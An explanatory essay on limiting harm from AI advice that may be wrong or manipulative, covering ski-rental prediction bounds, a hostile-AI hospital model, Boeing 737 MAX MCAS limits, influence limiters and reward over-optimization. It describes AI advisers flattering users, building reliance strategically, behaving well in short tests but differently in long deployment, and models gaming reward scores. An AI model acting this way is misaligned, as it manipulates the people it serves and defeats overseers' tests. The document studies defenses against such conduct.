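Some harmful advice doesn't shift the user's position at all. Cheng (2026) reports in *Science* that AI models responding to requests for personal advice affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments where participants discussed real conflicts in their lives, a flattering AI made them more convinced that they were right. Because its advice matched what they already thought, a filter based on distance from their view would not flag it, and a cap on shifts would have nothing to limit.

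## Can a decision rule bound the harm from one false recommendation?

People who can't tell manipulative advice from honest advice can still follow a rule that limits their losses either way. For some simple decisions, computer scientists have proved how large those losses can get. This work is part of learning-augmented algorithms, a field that studies how to use predictions that may be wrong. The field's standard example is a skier who doesn't know how long a trip will last.

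### Renting or buying skis

A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10. If the skier knew the length of the trip, they would rent for a trip of less than 10 days and otherwise buy on the first day, so the best possible cost is the number of days or 10, whichever is lower. Without any forecast, the best fixed plan is to rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. This break-even plan never costs more than 19, or 1.9 times the best possible cost.

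Suppose an AI predicts the length of the trip. A skier who believes it buys on the first day if the prediction is at least 10 days, and otherwise never buys. This is ideal when the AI is right. But if it predicts 3 days and the trip lasts 100, the skier pays 100 instead of 10, and a longer trip would make the loss larger.

Following the advice only some of the time doesn't bound the harm. If a coin toss decides whether to believe the AI or use the break-even plan, the 100-day trip costs 59.5 on average, and the average still rises without limit as the trip gets longer. Surveying the field in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about any such mixture. Giving an AI's recommendation a fixed fractional weight has the same weakness.

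A better rule comes from Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper. For a purchase price b, the skier picks a trust setting λ between 0 and 1 and then buys

at the start of day λb if the predicted trip is at least b days

at the start of day b/λ if the predicted trip is shorter

with fractions of a day rounded up. A smaller λ means more trust in the AI. The rule has two guarantees. If the prediction is right, the skier pays at most 1 + λ times the best possible cost, which is the consistency guarantee. Whatever the prediction says, the skier pays at most 1 + 1/λ times the best possible cost, which is the robustness guarantee.

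With λ = 0.5, the guarantees are 1.5 and 3. If the AI predicts a long trip, the skier rents for four days and buys on day 5, for a total of 14. A false prediction does the most harm here if the trip ends that same day, because renting throughout would have cost 5. If the AI predicts a short trip, the skier rents for 19 days and buys on day 20. A trip that lasts that long costs 29, when buying at the start would have cost 10. With λ = 0.2, the guarantees are 1.2 and 6.

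| Setting and prediction | Purchase day | Cost of a right prediction | Worst cost of a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5, long trip | 5 | 14 instead of 10 (1.4 times) | 14 instead of 5 (2.8 times) |
| λ = 0.5, short trip | 20 | nothing extra | 29 instead of 10 (2.9 times) |
| λ = 0.2, long trip | 2 | 11 instead of 10 (1.1 times) | 11 instead of 2 (5.5 times) |
| λ = 0.2, short trip | 50 | nothing extra | 59 instead of 10 (5.9 times) |

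The more trusting setting saves 3 on every long trip the AI predicts correctly. It costs 9 more than the cautious setting when the AI predicts a long trip but the trip ends after two days. If every wrong prediction of a long trip turned out this way, more than 75% of the AI's long-trip predictions would have to be right for the extra trust to lower the average cost.

The rule limits how far the AI can move the purchase from the break-even plan, which buys on day 10. With λ = 0.5, the AI can move it no earlier than day 5 and no later than day 20. A prediction of 1,000 days has the same effect as a prediction of 10, so a ski shop that controlled the AI would gain nothing by predicting more than 10 days. At most, it could sell skis on day 5 to someone who goes home that evening.

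*Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (Kim and Fan, 2026) applies the cap even more directly. The AI gives a probability for each possible trip length. The paper's "Clamp Policy" finds the purchase day that would be cheapest on average if those probabilities were right, then moves it into the range from λb to b/λ if it falls outside. Suppose the AI gives an 80% chance of a one-day trip and a 20% chance of a 30-day trip. The cheapest plan is to buy on day 2, at an average cost of 3.0. With λ = 0.5, the policy waits until day 5, which raises the average cost to 3.6, but the skier never pays more than 2.9 times the best possible cost, even if the probabilities come from a malicious source.

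### How good can the trade-off be?

A skier would like both guarantees to be close to 1, but Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, give a short proof that this is impossible. Suppose the AI predicts a very long trip, and the skier wants to pay at most 15 if it is right. The skier then has to buy by day 6, since five days of rental and the purchase add up to 15. But the trip might end on day 6, when renting throughout would have cost 6, so the skier would pay 2.5 times too much. Buying earlier makes this ratio worse. In general, any fixed plan that costs at most 1 + λ times the best possible when the AI is right has a worst case of at least

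1 + (b − 1) / (λb + 1)

As the purchase price b rises, this approaches 1 + 1/λ, which Kumar and colleagues' rule achieves. At a price of 10, rounding still leaves some slack, and buying on day 6 has a better worst case than buying on day 5.

Choosing the purchase day at random improves the trade-off. For expensive skis and λ = 0.5, the randomized rule's cost, averaged over the random draw, is at most 1.27 times the best possible cost when the AI is right and at most 2.54 times in any case. Wei and Zhang proved that no rule can improve on this combination. The bounds hold only if nobody who knows the draw can influence the length of the trip.

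*Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) shows that even the fixed rule is optimal only for the least favorable predictions. If the AI predicts a short trip, buying on day 10 instead of day 20 reduces the worst-case cost from 29 to 19, and it costs nothing extra if the prediction is right, because the trip is over by then. A prediction only slightly above 10 also calls for a different plan. If the AI predicts 11 days, the skier can rent for all 11 and buy only if the trip continues. This costs 1.1 times the best possible if the AI is right and at most 2.1 times if it is wrong, while buying on day 5 could cost 1.4 and 2.8 times, respectively.

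Waiting until day 20 still has an advantage. If the AI predicts 9 days and the trip lasts 10, a skier who waits pays 10, the lowest possible cost, while one who buys on day 10 pays 19. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Benomar and Perchet, 2025) adds a second setting that can put the purchase anywhere between these two dates without changing either guarantee. Later dates give more protection against small errors, while earlier dates lower the average cost. If the AI is on the correct side of 10 days 90% of the time and λ is 0.5, the average cost is at most 1.55 times the lowest possible with the early date and 1.65 times with the late one. More generally, *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) notes that a class of rules can all have the best trade-off and still respond differently to errors of intermediate size.

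### When a tiny error does the full damage

In some other problems, a rule with the best possible trade-off can fail badly after a tiny error. For example, a seller might receive offers between 1 and 100, one at a time, and have to accept or reject each on the spot. Without a forecast, the seller can accept the first offer of at least 10, which guarantees a tenth of the highest offer.

Now suppose an AI predicts the highest offer. One of the optimal rules guarantees half the highest offer if the AI is right and a fiftieth if it is wrong. Under this rule, if the AI predicts 50 or more, the seller holds out for at least 50. If the prediction is 50 and the highest offer is 49.99, the seller rejects it and may end up with 1. Benomar and Perchet call a rule brittle if an arbitrarily small error can reduce its performance to its worst-case guarantee.

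Brittleness is especially bad when the adviser is manipulative. An AI could deliberately hurt this seller by predicting 50 instead of 49.99, and nobody would find that suspicious.

Benomar and Perchet's remedy is to draw the seller's threshold at random, so the AI can no longer place its prediction just above it. In one version, the threshold falls between about 30 and 50, and both guarantees become about 21% weaker. *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (2025) points out that this approach gives up the optimal trade-off. Li and colleagues describe later rules for the same problem that keep the optimal trade-off and still lose performance only gradually as the error grows. But if the seller can sell a little at a time as prices change, every rule with the optimal trade-off is brittle.

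### What this means for an order of parts

The guarantees for the skier require knowing the exact cost of every outcome. Zhao and colleagues caution that no such guarantee applies to a language model's advice until someone precisely defines the decision and proves the guarantee for it. The trust setting must also be chosen before anyone knows how wrong the prediction is, and relaxing it based on the AI's track record requires a separate proof.

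In the purchasing system, a cap on changes to the planned order limits the harm. Suppose each surplus part costs $4 and each missing part costs $10 in lost profit. With a cap of 50 units, a false recommendation can raise the order by at most 50, which adds at most $200 to the cost of the original plan, whatever demand turns out to be. It can also lower the order by 50, which adds at most $500. A buyer who wants to risk no more than $200 in either case can allow increases of up to 50 units and decreases of up to 20.

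This guarantee is weaker than the skier's because it compares the result with the plan of 100 units, which may itself be bad. The break-even plan never costs more than 1.9 times the best possible cost, however long the trip, but a plan based on past sales has no such limit. If demand is 1,000 units, the plan alone loses $9,000 in profit, and the cap only ensures that false advice adds no more than $500 to that loss.

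A bound can also measure the extra cost as an amount instead of a ratio. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (Cui and Dinitz, 2026) studies a skier whose trip length is random and who gets a probability distribution for it from an AI. The skier doesn't need to know how accurate the distribution is. When its error is small, the skier pays on average at most on the order of √b more than under the best plan for the true distribution, where b is the cost of buying skis. This limit grows with the error but never exceeds the order of b log b.

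### Limiting how many decisions the AI can affect

Most choices in the manipulation experiments were between separate options, where capping the size of a change does little. Fudenberg and Liang instead limit the share of cases that the advice can affect.

In the model, a hospital decides which patients should get a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it scores 1, treating one who doesn't scores −1, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. The hospital's records show what share of patients need the treatment but not which ones. The hospital chooses an attribute that divides the patients into groups and asks the AI what share of each group needs treatment. If the answer contradicts its records, the hospital rejects it. Otherwise, the hospital treats every group in which the AI says at least half the patients need treatment. The AI knows the truth and is either entirely on the hospital's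 side or entirely against it.

In the earlier example of an undetectable false report, the attribute identifies exactly the 40% of patients who need treatment, but the AI gets the hospital to treat the other 60%. The hospital scores −0.6 per patient. It would have scored 0.4 with an honest report, and 0 without the AI, because it would have treated nobody.

Choosing an attribute that singles out fewer patients limits the harm. If 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute singles out 1%, the AI can affect only that 1%, because to get the rest treated it would have to report that at least 49.5% of all patients need treatment, well above the actual 25%. The hospital's score therefore stays between −0.01 and 0.01. Singling out a larger group, up to 25% of patients, raises the possible gain and the possible loss equally.

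More generally, if a share p of patients needs treatment, with p no more than one half, a hostile AI can get everyone outside the chosen group treated once the group's share reaches

1 − 2p

For p = 40%, this limit is 20%. Just below 20%, the worst score is about −0.2. At exactly 20%, the AI can get the other 80% of patients treated, three quarters of whom may not need treatment, and the worst score drops to −0.4. This gives the hospital three designs to consider, which Fudenberg and Liang call the distrust, hedge and trust points.

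| Design | Share the attribute singles out | Worst score | Best score | Best design if the chance of a hostile AI is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | none | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |
| Hedge | just under 20% | −0.2 | 0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Trust | 40% | −0.6 | 0.4 | below 1/3 |

The last column comes from weighting the worst score by the chance that the AI is hostile and the best score by the chance that it is helpful. At a 40% chance of a hostile AI, for example, hedging averages 0.04 and full trust averages 0.

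These thresholds favor the AI because the best score is the one achieved when the attribute reveals exactly who needs treatment. If the attribute had nothing to do with need, a helpful AI would add no benefit, while the false report about the 60% group would still cause a loss of 0.12 per patient. A hospital that expects most attributes to be uninformative should trust the AI less than the table suggests.

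The limit works worst when about half of the patients need treatment. If exactly half do, an attribute that singles out 1% also lets the AI get the other 99% treated. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, 65% of one subgroup of patients need treatment and 52% of another do. Hedging lets the AI affect up to 30% of the first subgroup but only 4% of the second. Hedging in the second subgroup therefore loses almost all the benefit of a helpful AI, and it becomes worthwhile only when the chance that the AI is hostile reaches about 48%, compared with 12.5% in the first. The doctor who caps an AI's probability has a similar problem, since the cap protects her least in close cases.

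The hospital can do better if it knows how much an attribute could reveal. Suppose 25% of patients need treatment and the AI is as likely to be hostile as helpful. Without this knowledge, the hospital gains nothing on average from using the AI. However, it might find an attribute that can identify patients who certainly need treatment but can never show that a group's rate of need is below about 13%. The best such attribute singles out about 13% of patients. A helpful AI then adds 0.13 per patient, while a hostile one subtracts only 0.10, because some of the patients it selects need treatment anyway. With attributes chosen this way, the AI is worth using until the chance that it is hostile reaches two thirds.

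### Smaller changes or fewer decisions?

Suppose the purchasing system uses a single AI report to set orders for 1,000 different parts. If the report can change each order by at most 50 units, a false report could still change all of them, for a total of 50,000 units. If the report can instead change only 1% of the orders, by any amount, 990 of them are safe, but any of the other ten could be for a million units.

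Counting cases is enough in Fudenberg and Liang's model because each wrongly treated patient adds the same harm. Orders vary in size and value, so the buyer needs both limits, which together cap the total change at 500 units. The buyer should also choose the ten orders before seeing the report, just as the hospital chooses its attribute in advance, because a manipulative AI would pick the orders where a mistake would do the most damage.

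The limits also differ in what they assume about the adviser and in what the designer has to know.

| Limit | What the adviser may be | What the designer has to know | What the limit provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ski-rental rule | anything, with no probability attached | the costs of renting and buying | a cost of at most 1 + 1/λ times the best possible |
| Share of patients affected | fully helpful or fully hostile, and aware of the truth | how many patients need treatment and how common each attribute is | a limit on how many patients get a treatment they don't need |
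| Trust region | honest with a known probability, otherwise anything | that probability and how reliable their own evidence is | the best average result that can be guaranteed |

These assumptions can lead to different advice. If the chance of a hostile AI is 5%, Fudenberg and Liang's hospital uses the trust design and follows any report that fits its records. Dworczak and Smolin's doctor, facing an AI that is honest 95% of the time, still treats any probability above about 83% as 83%. The doctor can adjust each report after seeing it, while the hospital can only decide beforehand how many patients the AI may affect.

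The hospital's limit depends on the accuracy of its records. If the records show that half of the patients need treatment when only a quarter do, the AI can get 99% of patients treated by using an attribute that was supposed to limit it to 1%.

Fudenberg and Liang also leave open what to do about an AI that is only partly at odds with the hospital, such as one that favors a particular manufacturer's device. The hedge design still scores no worse than −0.2 with such an AI, because no report that fits the records can do more harm. But the thresholds of one third and one half rest on the assumption that the AI is either fully helpful or fully hostile, so they don't show how far to trust this one.

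## Does a limit still hold when the AI advises many times?

The rules for the skier and the hospital limit the harm from one decision. But a purchasing system places an order every month, and a cap that keeps each order within 50 units of the starting decision may not stop the starting decision itself from shifting.

Suppose demand stays at 100 units a month, each part costs $4, and leftover parts are worthless. The AI recommends a huge order every month. If the buyer bases each month's plan on actual demand, the plan stays at 100 and every order is 150. The false advice costs $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. If the buyer instead bases each plan on the previous month's order, orders rise from 150 to 200 to 250, reaching 700 in the twelfth month. The year's surplus costs $15,600, although every order was within the cap.

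### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control program on the Boeing 737 MAX, had a limit of this second kind. It tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the plane meets the air at a steep angle. Unlike an AI adviser, MCAS acts directly, but pilots can counter what it does.

The US Federal Aviation Administration describes the original design of MCAS in its official review, *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). One command could move the stabilizer by at most 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds. The size of the command depended on the plane's speed and angle but not on the stabilizer's current position. Pilots could move the stabilizer back with a switch on the control wheel, but releasing the switch also reset MCAS. If the angle sensor still showed a steep angle,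 another command followed five seconds later. If the crew reversed 1 degree between two full commands, the stabilizer would end up 4 degrees from where it started.

The software used only one of the plane's two angle sensors. A false reading set off repeated nose-down commands on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 189 and 157 people. *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, lists four of these commands on the Ethiopian flight. By the end, the crew could not counter them with either the control columns or the switches.

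Boeing had assessed the danger of a false command before the 737 MAX entered service. Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, examined that assessment in their final report on the Lion Air crash, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) quotes the finding that Boeing's engineers considered only a single false command lasting three seconds, which moves the stabilizer 0.81 degrees, and not several in a row. Boeing had assumed that pilots could counter a false command with the control column alone, according to findings reproduced by the aviation news site AirInsight, but pilots could not do this after repeated commands.

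The original limit therefore relied on the crew to correct the problem quickly and completely. On the Lion Air plane's previous flight, a different crew had encountered the same fault, switched off the stabilizer motor and landed at their destination. The FAA concluded that an average crew could handle the failure. After the first crash, it ordered crews to follow a revised procedure while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came four months later. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilots in both accidents, who faced many alarms at once, had not responded as the safety assessment assumed.

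Boeing's redesign lets MCAS activate once each time the plane reaches a steep angle. Pilots can still interrupt the movement, but this no longer resets the limit. MCAS can command at most 2.5 degrees of nose-down movement in total during each event, and the angle has to fall well below the threshold before MCAS can act again.

A second limit covers the total movement over several events. MCAS shuts off for the rest of the flight if the stabilizer moves a set amount from its position at the first activation. Boeing chose the amount so that pilots can still hold the plane level with the control column alone, and the shutoff doesn't require them to notice anything. The software resets that starting position only after one minute on autopilot or five minutes of manual flight below the steep-angle threshold. The FAA expects the other changes to keep this limit from ever being reached.

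The new software also compares the two sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a certain time, MCAS shuts off for the rest of the flight. Two readings alone can't show which is wrong, and the same is true of one plan and one recommendation. Boeing could use neither reading because MCAS is not essential to ordinary flight. When the sensors roughly agree, the software takes the median of three values, the two readings and the value it used last, so a wavering reading has less effect.

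If the plane detects an electrical fault in one sensor, MCAS keeps working from the other alone, with no second reading to compare. A false reading from that sensor could still activate MCAS, but the limit on total movement would hold it to one command's worth. An FAA rule, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), made the new software mandatory.

### Influence that an adviser has to earn

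Boeing could calculate how much stabilizer movement a pilot can counter and set a total limit in advance, but a buyer has no such figure for an AI adviser. If every shift used up part of a fixed total, honest and dishonest advisers alike would eventually run out of influence.

In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), Resnick and Sami describe a way to make the total depend on the adviser's record. They developed it for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict what a user will like. Sellers have a reason to post fake ratings, and people could once buy votes on the article-sharing site Digg. An attacker can also create many accounts.

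Their method, the Influence Limiter, handles the ratings of an item one at a time. It records the prediction for a particular user just before and just after each rating. When that user later rates the item, the system can calculate how much each earlier rating reduced or increased the error of the prediction. Reductions add to a rater's credit, and increases subtract from it. On the next item, the system scales down the rater's influence until the most damage the rating could do is no more than

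credit so far + c/n

where n is the number of fake accounts the system has to withstand and c is the total damage the designer will accept.

The same approach could work for a purchasing system that forecasts weekly whether a part will run out. Suppose its own forecast is always 50% and the AI's is always 90%. The system scores each forecast by its squared error, as in the Brier score. The designer accepts total damage of 1 from up to 20 fake advisers, so each adviser gets an allowance of 0.05.

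Raising the forecast from 0.5 to q does the most damage if no shortage follows, because the error then rises from 0.25 to q². The highest forecast the AI can cause is therefore

q = √(0.25 + credit + 0.05)

In the first week this is √0.30, or 54.8%. There is a shortage, so the error is 0.205 instead of 0.250, and the AI earns a credit of 0.045. The table continues from there with rounded figures.

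| Week | Most damage allowed | Forecast after the advice | Shortage? | Change in credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 54.8% | yes | +0.045 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 58.8% | yes | +0.080 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 65.2% | yes | +0.129 |
| 4 | 0.305 | 74.5% | no | −0.305 |
| 5 | 0 | 50% | either | 0 |

An AI that gave three honest forecasts to prepare for one false one would do net damage of 0.05, its original allowance. A fixed limit of 0.05 damage per week would let an AI that was always wrong do 2.6 of damage in a year. It would also cap the forecast at 54.8%, even for an AI that was always right.

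This version is harsh on honest mistakes. An adviser that was sincerely wrong in week 4 would also have no influence in week 5, and without influence it could never earn more credit. Letting the adviser risk only part of its budget each week would avoid this, but good advice would then take longer to gain influence.

Under mild technical assumptions about the attack, an attacker with up to n fake accounts can do at most c of immediate damage in total across all accounts and items. Unlike the median, the method doesn't need most raters to be honest, because it checks each rater against the outcome instead of against the other raters.

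The Influence Limiter also gives raters a reason to be honest, because they gain the most influence by making their predictions as accurate as possible. With a fixed fractional weight, even a well-meaning adviser has to exaggerate to get the right order.

### The cost to honest advisers

The drawback is that the system ignores part of what new honest raters know. In the example, if an AI was right every week, the system would fully accept its 90% forecasts from week 6. With a tenth of the allowance, 0.005, this would happen from week 9. The delay grows slowly because the budget nearly doubles with each correct forecast while it is small, so making up for a tenfold cut takes only about three more doublings.

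Resnick and Sami prove the general version. The information lost from each honest rater, measured as additional prediction error over all the items they rate, is at most on the order of

log(n/c)

They also prove that any system with the same protection against n fake accounts must, in the worst case, discard information of this order from every honest rater.

The proof uses attackers who rate at random. Among 1,000 accounts that guess yes or no, about one will be right ten times in a row by luck. A system that gives a lot of influence to every account with ten right answers in a row would give it to that one too. Among a million accounts, about one will be right 20 times in a row. To be safe from lucky guessers, the system has to limit the influence of informed raters until their records are long enough to rule out luck, and the length required grows with the logarithm of the number of accounts.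 If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, the system has to ignore everyone.

In practice, a vendor whose AI has used up its allowance could offer a new copy, because starting one costs very little. A buyer could prevent this by giving each vendor a single allowance and counting the mistakes of all its copies against it.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* gives a different kind of guarantee for people who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. Each user's worst-case loss doesn't depend on the number of users, but it does rise with the number of dealings, though less than proportionally.

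The Influence Limiter's guarantee is also only as good as its measure of damage. Suppose the AI earns credit by forecasting shortages of $1 screws and uses it to make a false forecast about a $10,000 motor. The squared errors may balance even though the buyer loses more money on the motor than it saved on the screws. The purchasing system should therefore measure the adviser's credit in dollars.

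A harder problem is that the method scores only the immediate change in a prediction. A rating can also affect how the system interprets later ratings, and because recommender systems often use well-known formulas, an attacker can work out these effects in advance. Resnick and Sami leave protection against this delayed damage as an open problem. The buyer who starts each month from the previous month's order faces the same delayed damage. A false recommendation in January causes 50 surplus parts that month, which the system can count against the AI, but it also raises the starting point for every later month.

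### When reliance grows with use

Advice can also have a delayed effect on the person who receives it. Someone who asks an AI for driving directions may check them at first. If the directions are usually right, the person stops checking, and a year later they follow every turn and couldn't find the way alone. Oberman uses this example to introduce a model in which influence, the share of a person's behavior that follows the advice, changes over time.

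If ε is this share in round t, x the situation and m the AI's message, the first equation is

xₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − εₜ) · T₀(xₜ) + εₜ · D(xₜ, mₜ)

With probability 1 − ε the person does what they would have done anyway, and T₀ gives the likely results. With probability ε they do what the message recommends, and D gives the results of that. The second equation describes how the share changes:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) · εₜ + η(mₜ) · (1 − εₜ)

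Here δ is the fraction of existing reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly a message builds new reliance. Flattering or very engaging messages have a high η. Messages act only on behavior that doesn't follow the AI yet, so the share that does follow it grows more slowly as it rises. If η is 0.01 and nothing fades, 100 messages take this share from zero to 63%. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, it levels off at two thirds.

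A message can build reliance without changing any decision. The AI might tell the buyer, "Order 100, exactly as you planned. Your judgment on this part is excellent." This passes any cap or filter because it recommends what the buyer had already decided. After a year of such messages, the buyer may accept a recommendation of 300 without checking it.

Oberman proves that every message passes a check that only requires it to change the probabilities of what happens next by no more than ε, the share of the advice the person currently follows. A person who follows 10% of the advice can't be moved by more than 10%, and the limit rises as the person's reliance grows. The result depends heavily on the limit being defined this way. A fixed limit would also miss the messages that build reliance, but it could still stop a harmful recommendation later.

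Testing only at launch has a similar weakness. Users who ignore the AI on the first day may follow it most of the time a year later. In the model, a bound on the eventual loss cannot rule out losing almost everything if it depends only on the initial share and not on how long the relationship will last.

### Fifteen rounds and sixteen rounds

Whether the AI gains from building reliance depends on how long the relationship lasts. In Oberman's model, the user gives the AI approval each round, and gives more when they rely on it more. In one example, a message that builds reliance earns 0.1 less approval than the most helpful answer because it is slightly less useful. It raises the share ε by up to 0.01, which in turn raises approval in every later round by up to 0.01. Each round counts 95% as much as the one before.

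If the session lasts 15 rounds and then the share returns to zero, a reliance-building message in the first round pays off in the other 14. The gain is

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) = 0.097

which is less than the cost of 0.1. With a sixteenth round, the gain is 0.102, and the message becomes worthwhile.

The harm is tiny in a 16-round session, where only the first reliance-building message is worth sending for the AI, and it raises the share to 1%. In a 50-round session with the same numbers, the AI does best by building reliance for the first 27 rounds, which raises the share to about 24%. If the relationship never ends, the AI does best by building reliance for 64 rounds, and the share stops at about 47%. These figures are illustrative and don't justify limiting sessions to 15 messages, but they show that the same AI with the same goal can behave well in a short test and differently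 in a long deployment.

Regular resets work only if they restore the user's independence. Deleting the AI's memory of past conversations may not break the user's habit of following its advice. Oberman allows for this by including a share that doesn't return to zero after a reset, and points out that a persuasive AI might build a lot of trust within one session.

### What a lasting cap on influence bounds

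Oberman also considers a permanent cap on the share ε that nothing in the conversation can raise. Unlike a cap of 50 units, this cap limits only how often the person follows the advice. An automated purchasing system could enforce it by using the AI's advice for a randomly chosen 5% of orders. The cap would be much harder to enforce with a person who reads every recommendation.

The cap bounds what the AI can take from the person's ability to secure good outcomes in the future. If each round is worth between 0 and 1 to the person, and each later round counts γ times as much as the one before, the loss is at most

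cap / (1 − γ)²

When γ is 0.95, the whole future is worth at most 20. A 1% cap limits the loss to 4, but a 5% cap limits it only to 20, which is no protection because that is already the most that could be lost. The bound is this weak because following one piece of bad advice can spoil every later round as well as the current one.

The cap does not bound damage that has already happened and can't be reversed. Suppose one kind of order commits the company permanently to a bad supplier, and the AI recommends it every time. If the company follows the advice on a random 5% of occasions, the chance that it has avoided the commitment is 49% after 14 orders and 8% after 50. Resets don't solve this either, and Oberman leaves open what would. A company could reduce the problem by giving the AI no influence over permanent commitments.

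A cap also leaves the AI with an incentive to build reliance up to the limit. Short enough sessions remove that incentive, but on their own they don't limit the AI's influence within each session, so a designer may want both a cap and short sessions.

The model is not based on data, and Oberman calls its equation for reliance a caricature. It represents reliance with a single number, though someone might trust an AI on one subject and not on another. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan. A buyer who sees a recommendation of 300 might look into the market, discover that a competitor has closed, and order 250. The argument about messages that build reliance but shift nothing does not depend on these details, and it is the part most relevant to a cap on individual outputs.

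### A budget for a year of orders

Suppose a purchasing system caps the AI's change to each planned order and also limits net losses from following the AI to $600 a year. Before each order, the system calculates the most the change could cost, at $4 for each part added and $10 for each part removed, and reduces the change if that exceeds the remaining budget. Three useless increases of 50 parts would use up the $600, and the system would then place every later order as planned.

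Good advice replenishes the budget. If demand is 160 and the AI has raised the order from 100 to 150, the company sells 50 more parts and earns $500 more. The system can add that amount to the budget, so an adviser with a good record doesn't lose its influence after a few mistakes.

This calculation requires the true demand. If the company stocks 150 parts and sells them all, demand may have been 150 or 300, so the company has to record the requests it couldn't fill. The result may also be delayed. When parts take three months to sell, the AI can make three false recommendations before the first loss appears. The system should subtract the worst possible cost of each order from the budget immediately, and return the unused part once the result is known.

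The plan of 100 has to come from data that the AI's advice hasn't changed. Otherwise the AI can shift the plan itself, as in the year when orders rose to 700. Manual corrections also shouldn't restore the AI's budget. A buyer who cuts an inflated order back to 100 has prevented a loss, but that is no reason to give the AI another $200 to risk, just as a pilot's correction was no reason to let MCAS activate again.

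Somebody also has to decide when to raise the limits, and the AI may influence that person. Oberman warns that the people who run an institution's safeguards often use the same systems. A buyer who has come to like the AI's advice is the wrong person to approve a larger budget for it. The company could leave the decision to someone who sees only the orders and their results.

Even then, the buyer may get worse at planning from lack of practice, and neither a cap on influence nor a reset prevents this. A company can counter it by having the buyer plan a random sample of orders without the AI. Those orders would also show how good the unassisted plan still is, and the budget depends on that comparison.

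## Does limiting extreme scores help when AI judgments train other models?

AI companies use one model's judgments to train another, and researchers have directly tested limits on extreme judgments in this setting. People first compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score any answer. Training then makes a second model more likely to give high-scoring answers.

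The scores are imperfect. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The model being trained picked up the pattern and kept apologizing to get higher scores until training collapsed.

This kind of failure is called reward hacking or over-optimization. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that training a model hard enough to raise its scores from an imperfect reward model can eventually make its answers worse by a better standard. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) traces the problem mainly to the reward model's errors on the highest-scoring answers. A reward model that is wrong only about those answers can seem accurate early in training, when they are still rare.

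### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimated value tends to select an overestimate. Suppose a buyer compares ten suppliers, each of which would actually save the company $5,000 a year. The buyer's estimates of these savings are right on average, with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of $1,000. The highest of the ten estimates will average about $6,540, so the buyer should expect the chosen supplier to save about $1,540 a year less than estimated.

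*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. The expected disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations with two equally good options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the expected disappointment is never negative. The estimate for the truly best option is right on average. The chosen option's estimate is at least that high, and its true value is no higher than the best option's.

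An error that affects every option equally doesn't change which one is chosen. If the buyer has the wrong price for steel, all ten estimates may be too high, but their order stays the same.

When all the suppliers are equally good, the curse disappoints the buyer but costs no money. It costs money when some estimates are less reliable than others, because the unreliable ones are more likely to rank first by luck. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior expectation, giving noisy estimates less weight. Suppose savings typically vary around zero with a standard deviation of $1,000. An estimate of $3,000 with an error of $2,000 then shrinks to $600, while an estimate of $2,500 with an error of $500 shrinks only to $2,000, so the buyer should choose the second supplier.

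### Four limits and their formulas

In the table, r is an answer's score and γ is the probability of each answer before selection.

| Limit | Formula |
|---|---|
| Clipping | max(low, min(high, r)) |
| Bounded function, such as a sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^−(r − reference score)) |
| Lowest score from J reward models | min(r₁, r₂, …, r_J) |
| Quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q | new probability = γ/q in the top fraction, 0 elsewhere |

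Clipping treats all scores beyond the limit alike, whereas the sigmoid flattens gradually. If the reference answer scores 0, raising another answer's score from 0 to 2 increases its reward from 0.50 to 0.88, but raising the score from 8 to 10 adds only 0.0003 to the reward.

A worthless trick answer might score 1,000. A model that uses the trick on 1% of questions and scores 0 on the rest averages 10, while a model that improves every answer to a score of 2 averages 2, so unlimited scores favor the trick. With the sigmoid, the first model's average reward is 0.505 and the second's is 0.88.

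Developers usually also penalize the model for departing from its original behavior. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed. But if the original model gave the trick answer one time in a million, a trained model that gives it 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.08, less than the 0.19 produced by always picking the better of two ordinary answers.

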